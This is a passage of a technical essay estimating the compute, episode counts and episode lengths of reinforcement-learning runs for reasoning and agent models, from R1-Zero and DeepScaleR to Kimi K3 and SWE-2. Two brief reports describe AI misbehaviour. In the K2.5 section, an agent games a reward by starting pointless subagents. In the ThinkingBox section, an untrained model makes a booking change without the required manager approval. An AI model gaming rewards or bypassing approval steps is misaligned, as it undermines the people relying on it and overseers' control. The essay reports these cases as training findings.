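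Answers cut off at the token limit may account for some of the scatter. Nohara and colleagues capped training answers at 16,000 tokens, and a model that averages over 12,000 probably reaches that limit often. If the tests had a similar limit, unfinished answers would count as errors. The models were small and the runs short, so the best length of around 6,600 tokens doesn't apply to a model like R1. But a model like R1 can probably also drift during training to answers longer than the length at which it does best, so part of the cost of long episodes in published runs may be avoidable.

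### Comparing one run with another

MiniMax-M1's answers late in training were about 2.2 times as long as R1-Zero's, and its training took about 2.5 times as many GPU-hours. Two runs are weak evidence for a trend, but on a log-log graph they give a slope of about 1.2, close to Cotra's prediction of 1.

This agreement isn't meaningful, because the two runs differed in almost every other way too. MiniMax's attention design needs only about a quarter of R1's FLOP to generate 100,000 tokens, which lowers the cost of long outputs. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter model, MiniMax's training algorithm matched *DAPO* in half as many steps, which lowers the cost at every length. MiniMax's model started at 68 percent on AIME 2024 and gained 12 points, while R1-Zero started at 15.6 percent and gained 62. The lengths aren't directly comparable either, since R1-Zero's average covers training questions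 and MiniMax's covers test questions. Each of these differences could change the slope by more than its distance from 1.

The published costs also leave out work that came before the successful run. DeepSeek first tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, and its total of 147,000 GPU-hours and $294,000 for R1, including R1-Zero, doesn't cover those experiments. In MiniMax's training, the reward at first failed to grow, because the software that generated text and the software that trained on it computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Common default settings for the optimizer could also keep training from converging. MiniMax gives no cost for finding and fixing these problems.

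This omission matters more for long episodes than for short ones if long runs fail more often. MiniMax's garbled text appeared late in training at each new length limit. Artificial logic puzzles that had been useful at 40,000 tokens also destabilized the longer training until the company reduced their share. Longer episodes also slow the search for a fix. Epoch AI quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who points out that experiments are easy to repeat when a model responds instantly and much harder when it takes three hours. Researchers can run some experiments in parallel, but they often need one result before choosing the next experiment.

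## Published training runs of agent models

The records of agent training are less complete than those for reasoning models. Some give the number of turns but not tokens, and others give a context limit but no average length. The largest count, from Moonshot's Kimi K3, is of sandboxes rather than episodes. Moonshot described three agents between June 2025 and July 2026, the closest thing to a series from one developer.

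### From 23 steps to a swarm of agents

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent that answers questions with a search tool, a text browser and a tool for running code. The agent took an average of 23 steps per task and visited more than 200 web addresses. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from 8.6 to 26.9 percent, almost entirely because of reinforcement learning.

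Web pages fill a context window quickly, so an agent that kept everything could run out of space within 10 steps. Moonshot's software discarded documents the agent no longer needed, which let an episode run past 50 steps. In an early comparison, a model trained with this software took 30 percent more steps and scored higher.

Moonshot also gave the model a reason to finish early. In a successful episode of T steps, the reward for step i is

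r × γ^(T − i)

where r is the outcome reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Moonshot doesn't give its value. If γ were 0.95, the first step of a 20-step success would earn 0.38 of the reward, and the first step of a 50-step success only 0.08. The last step earns the full reward in both cases. The model therefore learns most from openings that lead quickly to an answer, and learns little about how to open a task that really does need 50 steps.

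The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model with 32 billion active parameters and a context of up to 262,144 tokens. In its "agent swarm" mode, a main agent splits a long task among subagents that work at the same time. Training updates only the main agent. The subagents are frozen earlier versions of the model, and the main agent treats their reports as it would a web page or a test result.

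Freezing the subagents simplifies credit assignment, because a subagent can do well in a failed episode or badly in a successful one. It also saves compute, because a frozen subagent's text only has to be generated, which takes about a quarter of the compute needed for text the model trains on. The team saved more compute by starting with small subagents and switching to larger ones later.

K2.5's training limits an episode by its "critical steps", which count the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. Suppose the main agent takes 10 steps and at one of them starts five subagents, which take 12, 20, 25, 28 and 30 steps. The agents take 125 steps in total, but the episode has only 40 critical steps. Compute depends on the 125 total steps and waiting time on the 40 critical steps, while only the main agent's 10 decisions share the final reward.

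To learn this, the main agent needed two rewards whose weights fell to zero during training. Without a reward for starting subagents, it tended to do everything itself. With that reward alone, it could score by starting pointless subagents, so the team added a reward for finished subtasks. On broad web searches, the swarm worked up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and scored 79.0 percent, compared with the single agent's 72.8 percent.

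### Kimi K3's million-token contexts

Five months later, *Kimi K3* extended reinforcement learning for agents to contexts of a million tokens, four times K2.5's limit. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains how training worked at this length, based on Moonshot's technical report and the code released with it.

Moonshot trained nine versions of the model, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort, and later merged them into one. Each problem had a token budget, and exceeding it earned a reward of −1. Moonshot started with the largest budget and then reduced it to produce the lower-effort versions. Mistral and MiniMax had instead raised the length limit during training of their reasoning models.

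Moonshot ran an experiment with million-token contexts on a few hundred GPUs. Generation and training shared the same chips, and the model's linear attention kept the memory for each episode small. The cache grows by 27,648 bytes per token, so it reaches about 29 GB at full length. If Moonshot had used K3's compressed form of full attention in all 93 layers, the cache would have reached about 112 GB, and the chips could have held only about a quarter as many episodes. Moonshot also moved cached text to ordinary memory when the chips didn't need it.

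Moonshot used partial rollout so that the longest episodes didn't hold up the rest. Once a set fraction of episodes had finished, it paused the others and their sandboxes, then resumed them in the next iteration. A per-token regularization term limited the harm from text generated by older versions of the model.

A few hundred GPUs can hold million-token episodes but can't produce very many. R1-Zero's training did about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per GPU-hour. At that rate, 300 GPUs would do about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a month. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and linear attention in three quarters of its layers, that is enough for:

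| Episode length | Episodes per month on 300 GPUs |
|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 3.7 million |
| 100,000 tokens | 310,000 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 12,000 |

Newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic could raise these numbers severalfold. Even so, a run of this size could complete only tens of thousands of full-length episodes a month. A million tokens was probably the maximum for an episode, with the average far lower.

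The length of K3's showcase runs doesn't help to estimate that average, because Moonshot did them with the finished model. It gave K3 up to 24 hours to speed up GPU code and had it design a chip in a single 48-hour run. It is also unclear how much K3 gains from its full million-token window. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, it scored 91.2 percent when the software compacted its context after 300,000 tokens and 90.4 percent when the software kept everything up to a million. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* lists the same million-token limit for K3's successor.

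### What 51 million sandboxes can reveal

Moonshot created 51,219,741 sandboxes while training and evaluating K3, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* and 许 (2026), *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*. 许 adds that the sandboxes came from 1,505,678 images, which are templates with a particular operating system and set of programs installed.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a simple design for coding tasks in which each agent episode has its own sandbox throughout. The tests that determine the reward run in that same sandbox, and the system then destroys it.

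K3's count is probably higher than its number of training episodes. It includes evaluation, in which the model attempts tasks without being trained on them. It may also include copies made for grading. *Kimi K3 Technical Report Clearly explained* says the system can start a new sandbox from the exact state of another, so that a grader can run tests without disturbing the original. Merging the nine versions added more, because the merged model generated its own episodes on the same infrastructure.

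The count is therefore an upper limit on the number of sandboxed episodes in K3's reinforcement learning, assuming no sandbox served more than one episode. If a tenth of the sandboxes were for evaluation and every training episode had one grading copy, the number of training episodes would be about 23 million. The count excludes episodes that need no sandbox, such as answering a mathematics question without tools.

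Moonshot opened each image 34 times on average. R1-Zero attempted each question somewhere between 26 and 67 times, so repetition may have been similar, though one image can serve many tasks. Variety changed more, from at most 208,000 questions to 1.5 million images.

A single well-run cluster could handle K3's total of 51 million. At 3 million a day, one unit of DeepSeek's sandbox system would take 17 days. K3's sandboxes could spend up to 98 percent of their lifetimes waiting for the model, so generating text limited training much more than running the tools did.

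### K3 and Cotra's sample count

Cotra's formula puts the number of training samples at 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters. Dividing by P gives the number of samples per parameter, which can be set beside K3's sandboxes per parameter. K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, so

51,219,741 / 2.78 trillion ≈ 0.000018

or one sandbox for every 54,000 parameters. The formula gives 5.5 samples for every parameter, about 15 trillion in all. Using active parameters, as in the earlier comparison with R1-Zero, narrows the gap but leaves it enormous:

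| Parameters counted | Sandboxes per parameter | Samples per parameter in the formula | Formula's total divided by sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (2.78 trillion) | 0.000018 | 5.5 | 300,000 |
| Active (104 billion) | 0.00049 | 10.6 | 22,000 |

Because the sandbox count is an upper bound, the formula overestimates the number of sandboxed episodes by at least these factors. For R1-Zero, the factor was about 90,000 when calculated with active parameters.

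The same formula is accurate to within a factor of about two for pretraining, if one token counts as one sample. For K2.5's base model, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, the formula gives about 7 trillion samples, and Moonshot pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens. This match is not very surprising, since the constants came mainly from language models, but it supports the earlier explanation that the formula overshoots for reinforcement learning because that training doesn't start from scratch.

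All of this tests the formula's level but not its slope, because K3 is a single data point and Moonshot published no matching run with shorter episodes.

### Shorter episodes from a better agent

The length of an episode depends on the agent as well as the task. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares two of the company's coding agents on 100 tasks from its own benchmark, FrontierCode, with three attempts at each task. SWE-2 has three levels of reasoning effort:

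| Agent | Average steps per attempt |
|---|---|
| SWE-1.7 | 127 |
| SWE-2, medium effort | 53 |
| SWE-2, high effort | 80 |
| SWE-2, maximum effort | 98 |

At medium effort, SWE-2 scored higher than SWE-1.7 with 58 percent fewer turns and 81 percent lower cost. Much of the saving came at the start of the task. SWE-1.7 read widely before changing anything and made its first real edit after a median of 48 steps, compared with 18 for SWE-2 at medium effort. Users had complained that SWE-1.7 explored too much on simple tasks.

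#### The cost penalty

Cognition trained SWE-2 with a reward that charges the model for what it spends:

R = S − λC

S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. Each effort level has its own λ, and a single training run covers all the levels.

Suppose that λ is 0.1 per dollar and the model makes four attempts at one task. With the group's plain average of 0.3 as the baseline, the rewards and advantages are:

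| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Success costing $1 | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| Success costing $3 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| Failure costing $1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Failure costing $3 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

Success still matters most, but cheap successes get more reinforcement than expensive ones. The penalty also lets the model learn from groups in which every attempt succeeds, which provide no training signal under a plain pass-or-fail reward. If two successes cost $1 each and two cost $3 each, the cheap ones each have an advantage of +0.1 and the expensive ones −0.1, so the model can keep learning to be brief on tasks it has already mastered.

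The wrong λ would train the model to work too little or spend too much, so Cognition set it from the starting model's own trade-off between cost and success. If an extra dollar raised the chance of success by 10 percentage points around medium effort, λ would be 0.1. Spending that dollar would then add 0.1 to the expected S and subtract 0.1 for cost, so simply working more or less would not change the expected reward. The model could raise its reward only by succeeding more often at the same cost or by spending less for the same success rate. At maximum effort, an extra dollar might add only 2 points, and λ would be 0.02.

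Moonshot's two methods handle length more crudely. Kimi-Researcher's reward decay gives shorter successes more reward by the same rule on every task, and K3's budget treats an answer that barely fits the same as one that uses half the allowance. Cognition also uses a baseline that weights episodes by length, and found that this made training much more stable.

#### What the comparison leaves open

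The shorter episodes can't be attributed to the penalty alone. SWE-2 started from Kimi K3, which has almost three times as many parameters as SWE-1.7's base model and had already been through extensive reinforcement learning for coding. Cognition also tripled the number of training environments and improved the programs that check the results. On the FrontierCode tasks, SWE-2 scored 50.0 percent, K3 44.2 percent and SWE-1.7 42.0 percent. Cognition's step counts don't include K3, which may already have taken far fewer steps than SWE-1.7 before Cognition trained it.

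Fewer turns don't necessarily mean less compute. If SWE-2's active parameters also tripled and each turn was about as long as before, an attempt with 58 percent fewer turns would take about 25 percent more FLOP. The step counts come from tests of the finished agents. Training episodes were probably about as long near the end of the run, but Cognition doesn't report their length.

A comparison of a single model before and after training shows a smaller effect in the same direction. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on GLM-5.3 Flash, an open model, for work in finance, law, consulting and operations. The reward came from detailed grading criteria because a program can't check a legal memo the way it can check code. After training, the model's average score on six benchmarks was 4.1 points higher, and it wrote 6.5 percent fewer tokens.

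For agents, length and skill don't have to rise together as they did in R1-Zero's run. Kimi-Researcher improved when it could take more steps because it had been running into a limit, while SWE-1.7 was within its limit and took some unnecessary steps. This complicates plotting training cost against episode length, since the same task can take one agent 127 steps and a better one 53.

Better starting models may also need fewer updates. Feng and Bertoncini trained Kimi K3 on a difficult long coding task, and within a day and 50 steps it matched what a model with around 300 billion parameters had reached in several days. They say larger models generally tend to improve faster on new tasks. They don't give the number of episodes per step, so the saving may be more in time than in episodes.

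### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took nearly 4 percent as much chip time as pretraining. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek reported that post-training used more than 10 percent as much compute as pretraining. Post-training includes more than reinforcement learning, but the share had clearly grown. DeepSeek built about 1,800 artificial environments for agent training, with some 85,000 tasks.

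Nobody outside Moonshot can calculate the same share for K3, because *Kimi K3* doesn't give the number of chips, tokens or GPU-hours used for pretraining, and NVIDIA's page for the model lists the training data size as undisclosed. For K2.5, Moonshot plots accuracy on image tasks against reinforcement-learning compute, but the compute axis has no numbers.

Any rough estimate of the compute used for K3's reinforcement learning depends heavily on the missing average episode length. If Moonshot pretrained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, about as many as K2.5 and its base model together, pretraining would have taken 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If all 51.2 million sandboxes were training episodes of 10,000 tokens, reinforcement learning would have used about 2 percent as much compute. It would have used about 26 percent as much at 100,000 tokens per episode, and more than six times as much at a million, which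 is another reason to think that most episodes were much shorter than a million tokens.

Differences in design make developers' budgets hard to compare even when they are public. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* notes that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and K3 has 104 billion. Leaving aside the compute used for attention, DeepSeek-V4-Pro can therefore process about twice as many tokens for the same compute. Z.ai's method for GLM-5.2 runs one episode per task, while group sampling might run eight or sixteen, so it could use far fewer episodes for the same tasks.

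### Whether the number of episodes rose with length

Episodes certainly had room to grow between 2025 and 2026. R1-Zero's limit was 32,768 tokens for most of its run, and K3's was about a million. Whether longer episodes also meant more of them is much harder to tell, because the agent records give so few of the necessary figures:

| Agent | Steps per task | Context limit (tokens) | Size of training |
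|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Researcher (June 2025) | 23 on average, over 50 possible | – | – |
| Kimi K2.5 (February 2026) | – | 262,144 | – |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | – | 1,048,576 | At most 51.2 million sandboxed episodes |
| SWE-1.7 | 127 in tests | – | – |
| SWE-2 (September 2026) | 53 to 98 in tests | – | Three times SWE-1.7's environments |

Dashes mark gaps. More environments needn't mean more episodes, since a developer can run fewer attempts in each.

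The only two numbers worth comparing are R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes and K3's maximum of 51.2 million sandboxes. K3's total is up to 9.6 times as large, but Moonshot's sandboxes were shared among nine versions of the model, while DeepSeek trained only one. An even split would give each version at most 5.7 million, almost the same as R1-Zero. Counting by domain may be fairer, because the lower-effort versions in each domain grew out of the training at full effort. That gives up to 17 million per domain.

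These ceilings also limit how steeply training cost could have risen with length. R1-Zero's episodes averaged about 7,000 tokens. If K3's averaged 100,000, the low end of the range for agents in Zhang's survey, and if cost per episode rose in proportion to length, the steepest possible slopes are:

| How K3's sandboxes are divided | Most episodes | Compared with R1-Zero | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
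| Not at all | 51.2 million | 9.6 times | 1.9 |
| Evenly among three domains | 17.1 million | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
| Evenly among nine versions | 5.7 million | 1.1 times | 1.0 |

Cotra's formula predicts a slope of 1. The actual slopes would be lower if many of the sandboxes were for evaluation and grading, and nothing in the records sets a minimum. The slopes depend just as much on the assumed length. At an average of 20,000 tokens, the slope in the first row would be 3.2.

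The number of episodes per trained version probably stayed level or fell, while the total used to produce one released model may have risen, but these figures are only enough for a guess.

That comparison also mixes a reasoning model trained directly from a base model with agents trained from much stronger starting models. Isolating the effect of episode length would require two runs from the same starting model, with the number of episodes, their average length and the resulting improvement reported for each. Moonshot and Cognition have not published all of these figures for such a pair of runs.

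## Budgets of open replications

Many smaller teams, unlike Moonshot and Cognition, publish their code, training problems and settings, so outsiders can count the episodes and sometimes repeat the training. Many of these projects set out in 2025 to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's gains with smaller models.

### From a budget to the cost of an episode

For DeepScaleR, a 2025 Berkeley project, Luo, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They started from a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs. The training took 3,800 A100 GPU-hours, which they priced at $4,500. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8 to 43.1 percent, slightly above the 40.0 percent of OpenAI's o1-preview.

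The team raised the limit on answer length twice during the run. The model's page, Hugging Face's *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, lists the steps and batch sizes, and Hugging Face's *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview* gives the accuracy at the end of each stage:

| Length limit (tokens) | Steps | Episodes per step | Episodes | AIME 2024 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,040 | 128 × 8 = 1,024 | 1.06 million | 33% |
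| 16,000 | 480 | 128 × 16 = 2,048 | 0.98 million | 38% |
| 24,000 | Up to 200 | 128 × 16 = 2,048 | Up to 0.41 million | 43% |

With 200 steps in the last stage, the run had 2.46 million episodes, so

3,800 GPU-hours / 2,460 thousand episodes ≈ 1.5 GPU-hours per thousand episodes

Each episode took about 5.6 seconds of GPU time and cost about a fifth of a cent. If the last stage was much shorter than 200 steps, the GPU time per episode rises towards about 6.8 seconds.

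The cost per token depends on how long the answers were. If they averaged half the limit at each stage, the model generated

1.06 million × 4,000 + 0.98 million × 8,000 + 0.41 million × 12,000 ≈ 17 billion tokens

and the cost was 3,800 / 17,000, or about 0.22 GPU-hours per million tokens. It can't have been much below 0.11, because that would require every answer to fill the limit. R1-Zero's model has about 25 times as many active parameters, and by the earlier estimate of its tokens it took 2.4 to 3.3 GPU-hours per million on faster chips.

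Dollar figures are less reliable than GPU-hours because rental prices vary. DeepScaleR's budget works out to $1.18 per A100-hour. *DRT* (2026), a project that trained a model to reason about images, used Amazon's listed price of about $2.21. At that price, DeepScaleR would have cost about $8,400.

### Raising the length limit in stages

A staged run starts with a length limit shorter than many of the model's answers. Answers that hit the limit count as wrong, so the model learns to finish sooner. When accuracy stops improving, the developer raises the limit, and the model can write longer answers to problems that need them. Early steps take less time because the answers are short.

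Luo and colleagues estimated that directly replicating DeepSeek-R1's experiments, with about 8,000 steps and a limit of at least 32,000 tokens, would take at least 70,000 A100-hours even for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their own run, DeepScaleR, took about one-eighteenth as many, but they compared it with this estimate, not with a second run. Raising the token limit in stages accounts for only part of the difference. DeepScaleR ran for about 1,720 steps, 4.7 times fewer, and each step took about a quarter as many GPU-hours, 2.2 instead of 8.75.

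The stages alone probably account for only part of the 18-fold reduction. If all 2.46 million episodes had used a 24,000-token limit and still averaged half of it, the model would have generated about 29 billion tokens instead of 17 billion. By this estimate, the stages reduced the number of generated tokens by around 40 percent, and perhaps reduced chip time by more, since long answers also slow generation. The rest of the reduction comes from doing less training, which was possible because the starting model could already reason at length.

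He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, compared a fixed limit on episode length with one raised during training, a comparison that DeepScaleR lacks. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, also previously trained on R1's outputs, with 1,024 episodes per step. One copy had a limit of 16,000 tokens throughout, and the other had a limit of 8,000 until step 540 and 16,000 after that. Both reached about 60 percent on AIME 2024 after roughly 1,000 steps, but the run that started with the lower limit finished about 100 hours sooner.

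The two Skywork copies therefore needed about the same number of episodes, roughly a million, and the staged run saved time only because its early episodes were shorter. During the first half of training, the model learned about as much from an episode of at most 8,000 tokens as from one of up to 16,000. This fits the assumption in Cotra's formula that the number of samples needed does not depend on episode length, but the comparison covers only one model and a twofold difference in the token limit.

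Starting with a tight limit can cut off answers before they finish. When He and colleagues began training another 7-billion-parameter model at 8,000 tokens, the limit cut off about 40 percent of its answers. For the first 100 steps, its training accuracy rose mainly because more answers finished in time, while accuracy among the finished answers fell sharply. DeepScaleR's starting model scored 22.9 percent on AIME 2024 at the beginning of the 8,000-token stage, compared with 28.8 percent in the team's main results, presumably because the limit cut off some correct solutions.

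He and colleagues tried leaving cut-off answers out of the update, as *DAPO* does. In one version, finished answers became more accurate, but more answers hit the limit and overall training accuracy fell. All versions were equally accurate when tested with 32,000 tokens. They kept the ordinary penalty for cut-off answers because it trained the model to give shorter answers. During the first stage, the average answer on AIME 2024 shrank from about 12,500 to 5,400 tokens with comparable accuracy. Later stages increased both answer length and accuracy.

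The method also works for programming. Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview* describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 24,000 programming problems, again starting from a model trained on R1's outputs. Its score on LiveCodeBench rose from 53 to 60.6 percent. Answers were limited to 16,000 tokens in the first stage of training and 32,000 in the second. The developers left cut-off answers out of the update, and they credit this for the model's ability to use 64,000 tokens in tests.

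The exact timing of the stages may not matter much. *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview-Reproduce* reports an independent attempt to reproduce DeepScaleR on one machine with eight GPUs. This run ended the 8,000-token stage after 580 steps, compared with 1,040 in the original, then trained for 430 steps at each of the longer limits. The resulting model averaged 56.7 on the project's benchmarks, compared with 57.0 for the original.

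### Three runs from the same base model

DeepSeek, *DAPO* and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) each trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model and reached nearly the same accuracy on AIME 2024. DeepSeek used the model to test its R1-Zero method at a smaller size. *DAPO* started near zero on AIME and reached 50 percent with half as many updates as DeepSeek. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* used PPO with a critic and reported using only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps.

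Counting in episodes changes the order. DeepSeek used 512 episodes per step, while Hu and colleagues used 8,192 (128 problems with 64 attempts each). *DAPO* also generated 8,192 episodes at a time but split them into 16 updates of 512.

| Run | Updates | Episodes | Distinct problems | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 10,000 | Over 5.1 million | – | 47.0% |
| *DAPO* | About 5,000 | About 2.6 million | 17,000 | 50% |
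| Hu and colleagues | 1,200 | 9.8 million | 129,000 | 48.1% |

The run with the fewest steps used the most episodes, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's and nearly four times as many as *DAPO*'s. The table excludes the groups of attempts that *DAPO* discarded as uninformative. Fewer, larger steps can still save time, since a developer with enough chips can generate the episodes of one step in parallel.

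Much of the difference is due to method. *DAPO* reports that plain GRPO reached only 30 percent on the same model. Changes to clipping, averaging and the handling of long answers raised this to 42 percent, and discarding the uninformative groups added the last 8 points. The choice of algorithm can therefore change the number of episodes needed for a given result several-fold, even with the same starting model and subject. A difference that large could easily hide the effect of episode length in a comparison of two teams' runs.

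Hu and colleagues found that training on only the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set soon stopped improving the model, while a larger and more varied collection kept improving it. For the last 100 steps, they used about 13,000 hard problems that the model had solved in fewer than 4 of 64 attempts. Yet *DAPO* did as well with 17,000 problems in total, attempting each about 150 times.

### Costs at different model sizes

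Hu and colleagues don't report GPU-hours. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) estimates that their 32-billion-parameter run cost $103,000, or about 40,000 H100-hours, based on the published settings and the speed of *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a comparable project that trained ten base models with one simple recipe. *SimpleRL-Zoo*'s 7-billion-parameter run used about 8,000 problems and roughly 100 steps of 8,192 episodes each.

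| Run | Parameters | Episodes | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per thousand episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 7 billion | 0.8 million | 240 (H100) | 0.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | 2.5 million | 3,800 (A100) | 1.5 |
| Hu and colleagues | 32 billion | 9.8 million | About 40,000 (H100, estimated) | About 4 |

R1-Zero's run, on the chips and hours in *DeepSeek-R1*, comes to about 19.

DeepScaleR's model is less than a quarter the size of the *SimpleRL-Zoo* model, but each of its episodes took five times as many GPU-hours. DeepScaleR's older chips explain some of this. The starting model probably explains more, because models trained on R1's outputs already write long answers. He et al. report that these models average over 10,000 tokens on AIME 2024, whereas a base model's answers are short at first. A team that starts from a model trained on R1's outputs needs less training to reach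 a given score, but has to generate long episodes from the first step.

Total budgets vary even more among models of the same size. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026), which trains reasoning models to be more concise, typically used 32 H800 chips for around 10 days on a 7-billion-parameter model. That is about 7,700 GPU-hours, 32 times as many as *SimpleRL-Zoo* used at that size. In *Anti-Length Shift*, a 21-fold increase in model size, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, raised the budget less than sixfold, from about 2,700 to 15,400 GPU-hours.

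### Open agent runs

Agent runs are harder to convert because few papers report both GPU-hours and episodes. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) comes close to reporting both. It used 750 A100-hours to train a research agent, which searches for sources and writes an answer, on 9,000 questions. The project cost about $1,700, including data and a short round of fine-tuning.

If the agent run went through the 9,000 questions about once, with 8 to 16 attempts at each, it had 72,000 to 144,000 episodes and took 5 to 10 A100-hours per thousand episodes. DeepScaleR took 1.5 A100-hours per thousand. An agent episode would then take only about three to seven times as much A100 time as a reasoning episode, without adjusting for model size. The agent run still used fewer A100-hours in total because it had far fewer episodes.

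*DEEPRUBRIC* attributes its low budget to better feedback. A judge grades each answer against a detailed list of criteria built from a tree of evidence for the question. After 140 training steps, the agent averaged 68.3 on three benchmarks, about the same as the 68.2 that DR Tulu, an earlier open agent, reached after 1,900. DR Tulu cost more than $30,000. DEEPRUBRIC's agent needed 13.6 times fewer steps but only 6.8 times fewer episodes, because it used about twice as many episodes per step. Under Cotra's definition, better feedback should produce this kind of saving, though the two projects also trained on different questions. More passes through the same 9,000 questions didn't help and sometimes made the agent worse, so the team collected 9,000 more.

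GPU-hours also leave out what an agent's tools cost. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter research agent whose episodes can need hundreds of searches. With live web search, an episode spent 186 seconds waiting for results, and search fees came to $4,548. The team then built a local collection of web pages for the agent to search, which reduced the waiting time to 0.8 seconds and the fees to $17.52. The agent trained on this collection did at least as well on the live web as one trained with live search. Live search also has rate limits, so beyond some point adding chips no longer speeds up training.

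Small experiments in simulated environments use much less compute. *SkillGraph* (2026) trained agents on four A100 GPUs, using about 126 GPU-hours for ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text, and 46 for WebShop, a simulated shop.

#### KLong's time limits

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied staged limits to some of the longest episodes in open training. Their 106-billion-parameter agent reads a research paper and tries to reproduce its results by writing code and running experiments. A complete attempt can take more than 12 hours, which they considered too long for reinforcement learning.

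They first trained the model to imitate thousands of attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The attempts were too long for the context window, so they cut each one into overlapping pieces and put the paper at the start of every piece. They then ran reinforcement learning, limiting each attempt to two hours at first, then four, then six. When time ran out, a judge model graded whatever code the agent had written.

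| Stage | Score on PaperBench |
|---|---|
| Before training on long attempts | 38.6 |
| After imitation | 55.9 |
| Two-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Four-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Six-hour limit | 62.6 |

Imitation accounted for 17.3 of the 24 points gained. It also lengthened the agent's average attempt from 115 turns and 1.5 hours to 733 turns and 8.9 hours. The agent's attempts were already longer than reinforcement learning allowed, but training on shortened attempts still raised the score by the other 6.7 points.

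Partial credit probably helped here. A mathematics answer cut off at the limit gets no credit, but half-finished code can meet some of the judge's criteria, so an attempt stopped after two hours still provides useful feedback. The largest gain came with the longest limit, but Liu and colleagues don't report results for a copy of the model trained for the same total time with the limit kept at two hours, so some of the later gains may come from additional training.

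With the fixed limit, most attempts started and ended together, so thousands of grading requests could arrive at once while the chips that run the agent sat idle. To keep the chips busy, the team started the next round of attempts during grading and carried over unfinished attempts.

Outside PaperBench, the gains from reinforcement learning were small and could be due to chance. The agent solved 314 of 500 software repair tasks, up from 304, and 8 of 48 hard command-line tasks, up from 7.

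#### Short runs with late-2026 models

Newer starting models can improve within a few dozen steps. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B for 50 steps on simulated office and customer-service tasks, with a reward based on the records the agent left behind. In one test, a traveller asks for a hotel booking change that needs a manager's approval. The untrained model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, and the trained one never did. The trained model was also much more consistent across the full set of 507 tasks, where the number it completed correctly in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107.

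Elapsed time can limit long-episode training more than GPU-hours do. 机器之心's *64张B300、不到5天，FireFlash比肩Fable 5与GPT-6Sol，单任务成本低30倍！* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes an agent for long terminal and programming tasks, trained on 64 of Nvidia's B300 chips in under five days. That is at most 7,680 GPU-hours, about twice DeepScaleR's total, though the B300s are much faster than the chips DeepScaleR used. A single training episode can last three hours, so if every update had waited for one that long, five days would have allowed at most 40 updates.

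### How much of the gain the budget paid for

The low budgets show that a small team can improve an existing model at a narrow task for a few thousand dollars, but not that it could train the same ability from scratch for that sum. Hu and colleagues also applied their recipe to a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, which reached only 3.5 percent on AIME 2024. DeepScaleR's model is the same size and reached 43.1 percent, but it started at 28.8 percent. Most of its ability came from R1's outputs, and DeepScaleR's $4,500 doesn't include the cost of producing R1.

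Reinforcement learning can also be a small part of a project's budget. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 GPU-hours for a 40-step reinforcement learning run, compared with about 17,200 for supervised fine-tuning and about 35,000 for further pretraining. Its totals exclude tests, retries and discarded runs. In *DRT*, reinforcement learning cost about $4,250 of the $13,200 total, roughly half as much as fine-tuning.

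Some of the improvement on easier benchmarks may need hardly any training. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* observes that a model trained by reinforcement learning differs from its base model on only about 2 percent of tokens, mostly where the base model was uncertain. Its method, ReasonMaxxer, collects 20 attempts at each of 150 problems and keeps 50 problems with both right and wrong answers. It then trains a small adapter to favour the uncertain tokens that led to right answers and avoid those that led to wrong ones. This costs $4 to $25. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised MATH-500 accuracy from 58.6 to 70.6 percent. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reached 65.6 percent, and the run by Hu and colleagues, which cost an estimated $6,300, reached 73.2 percent.

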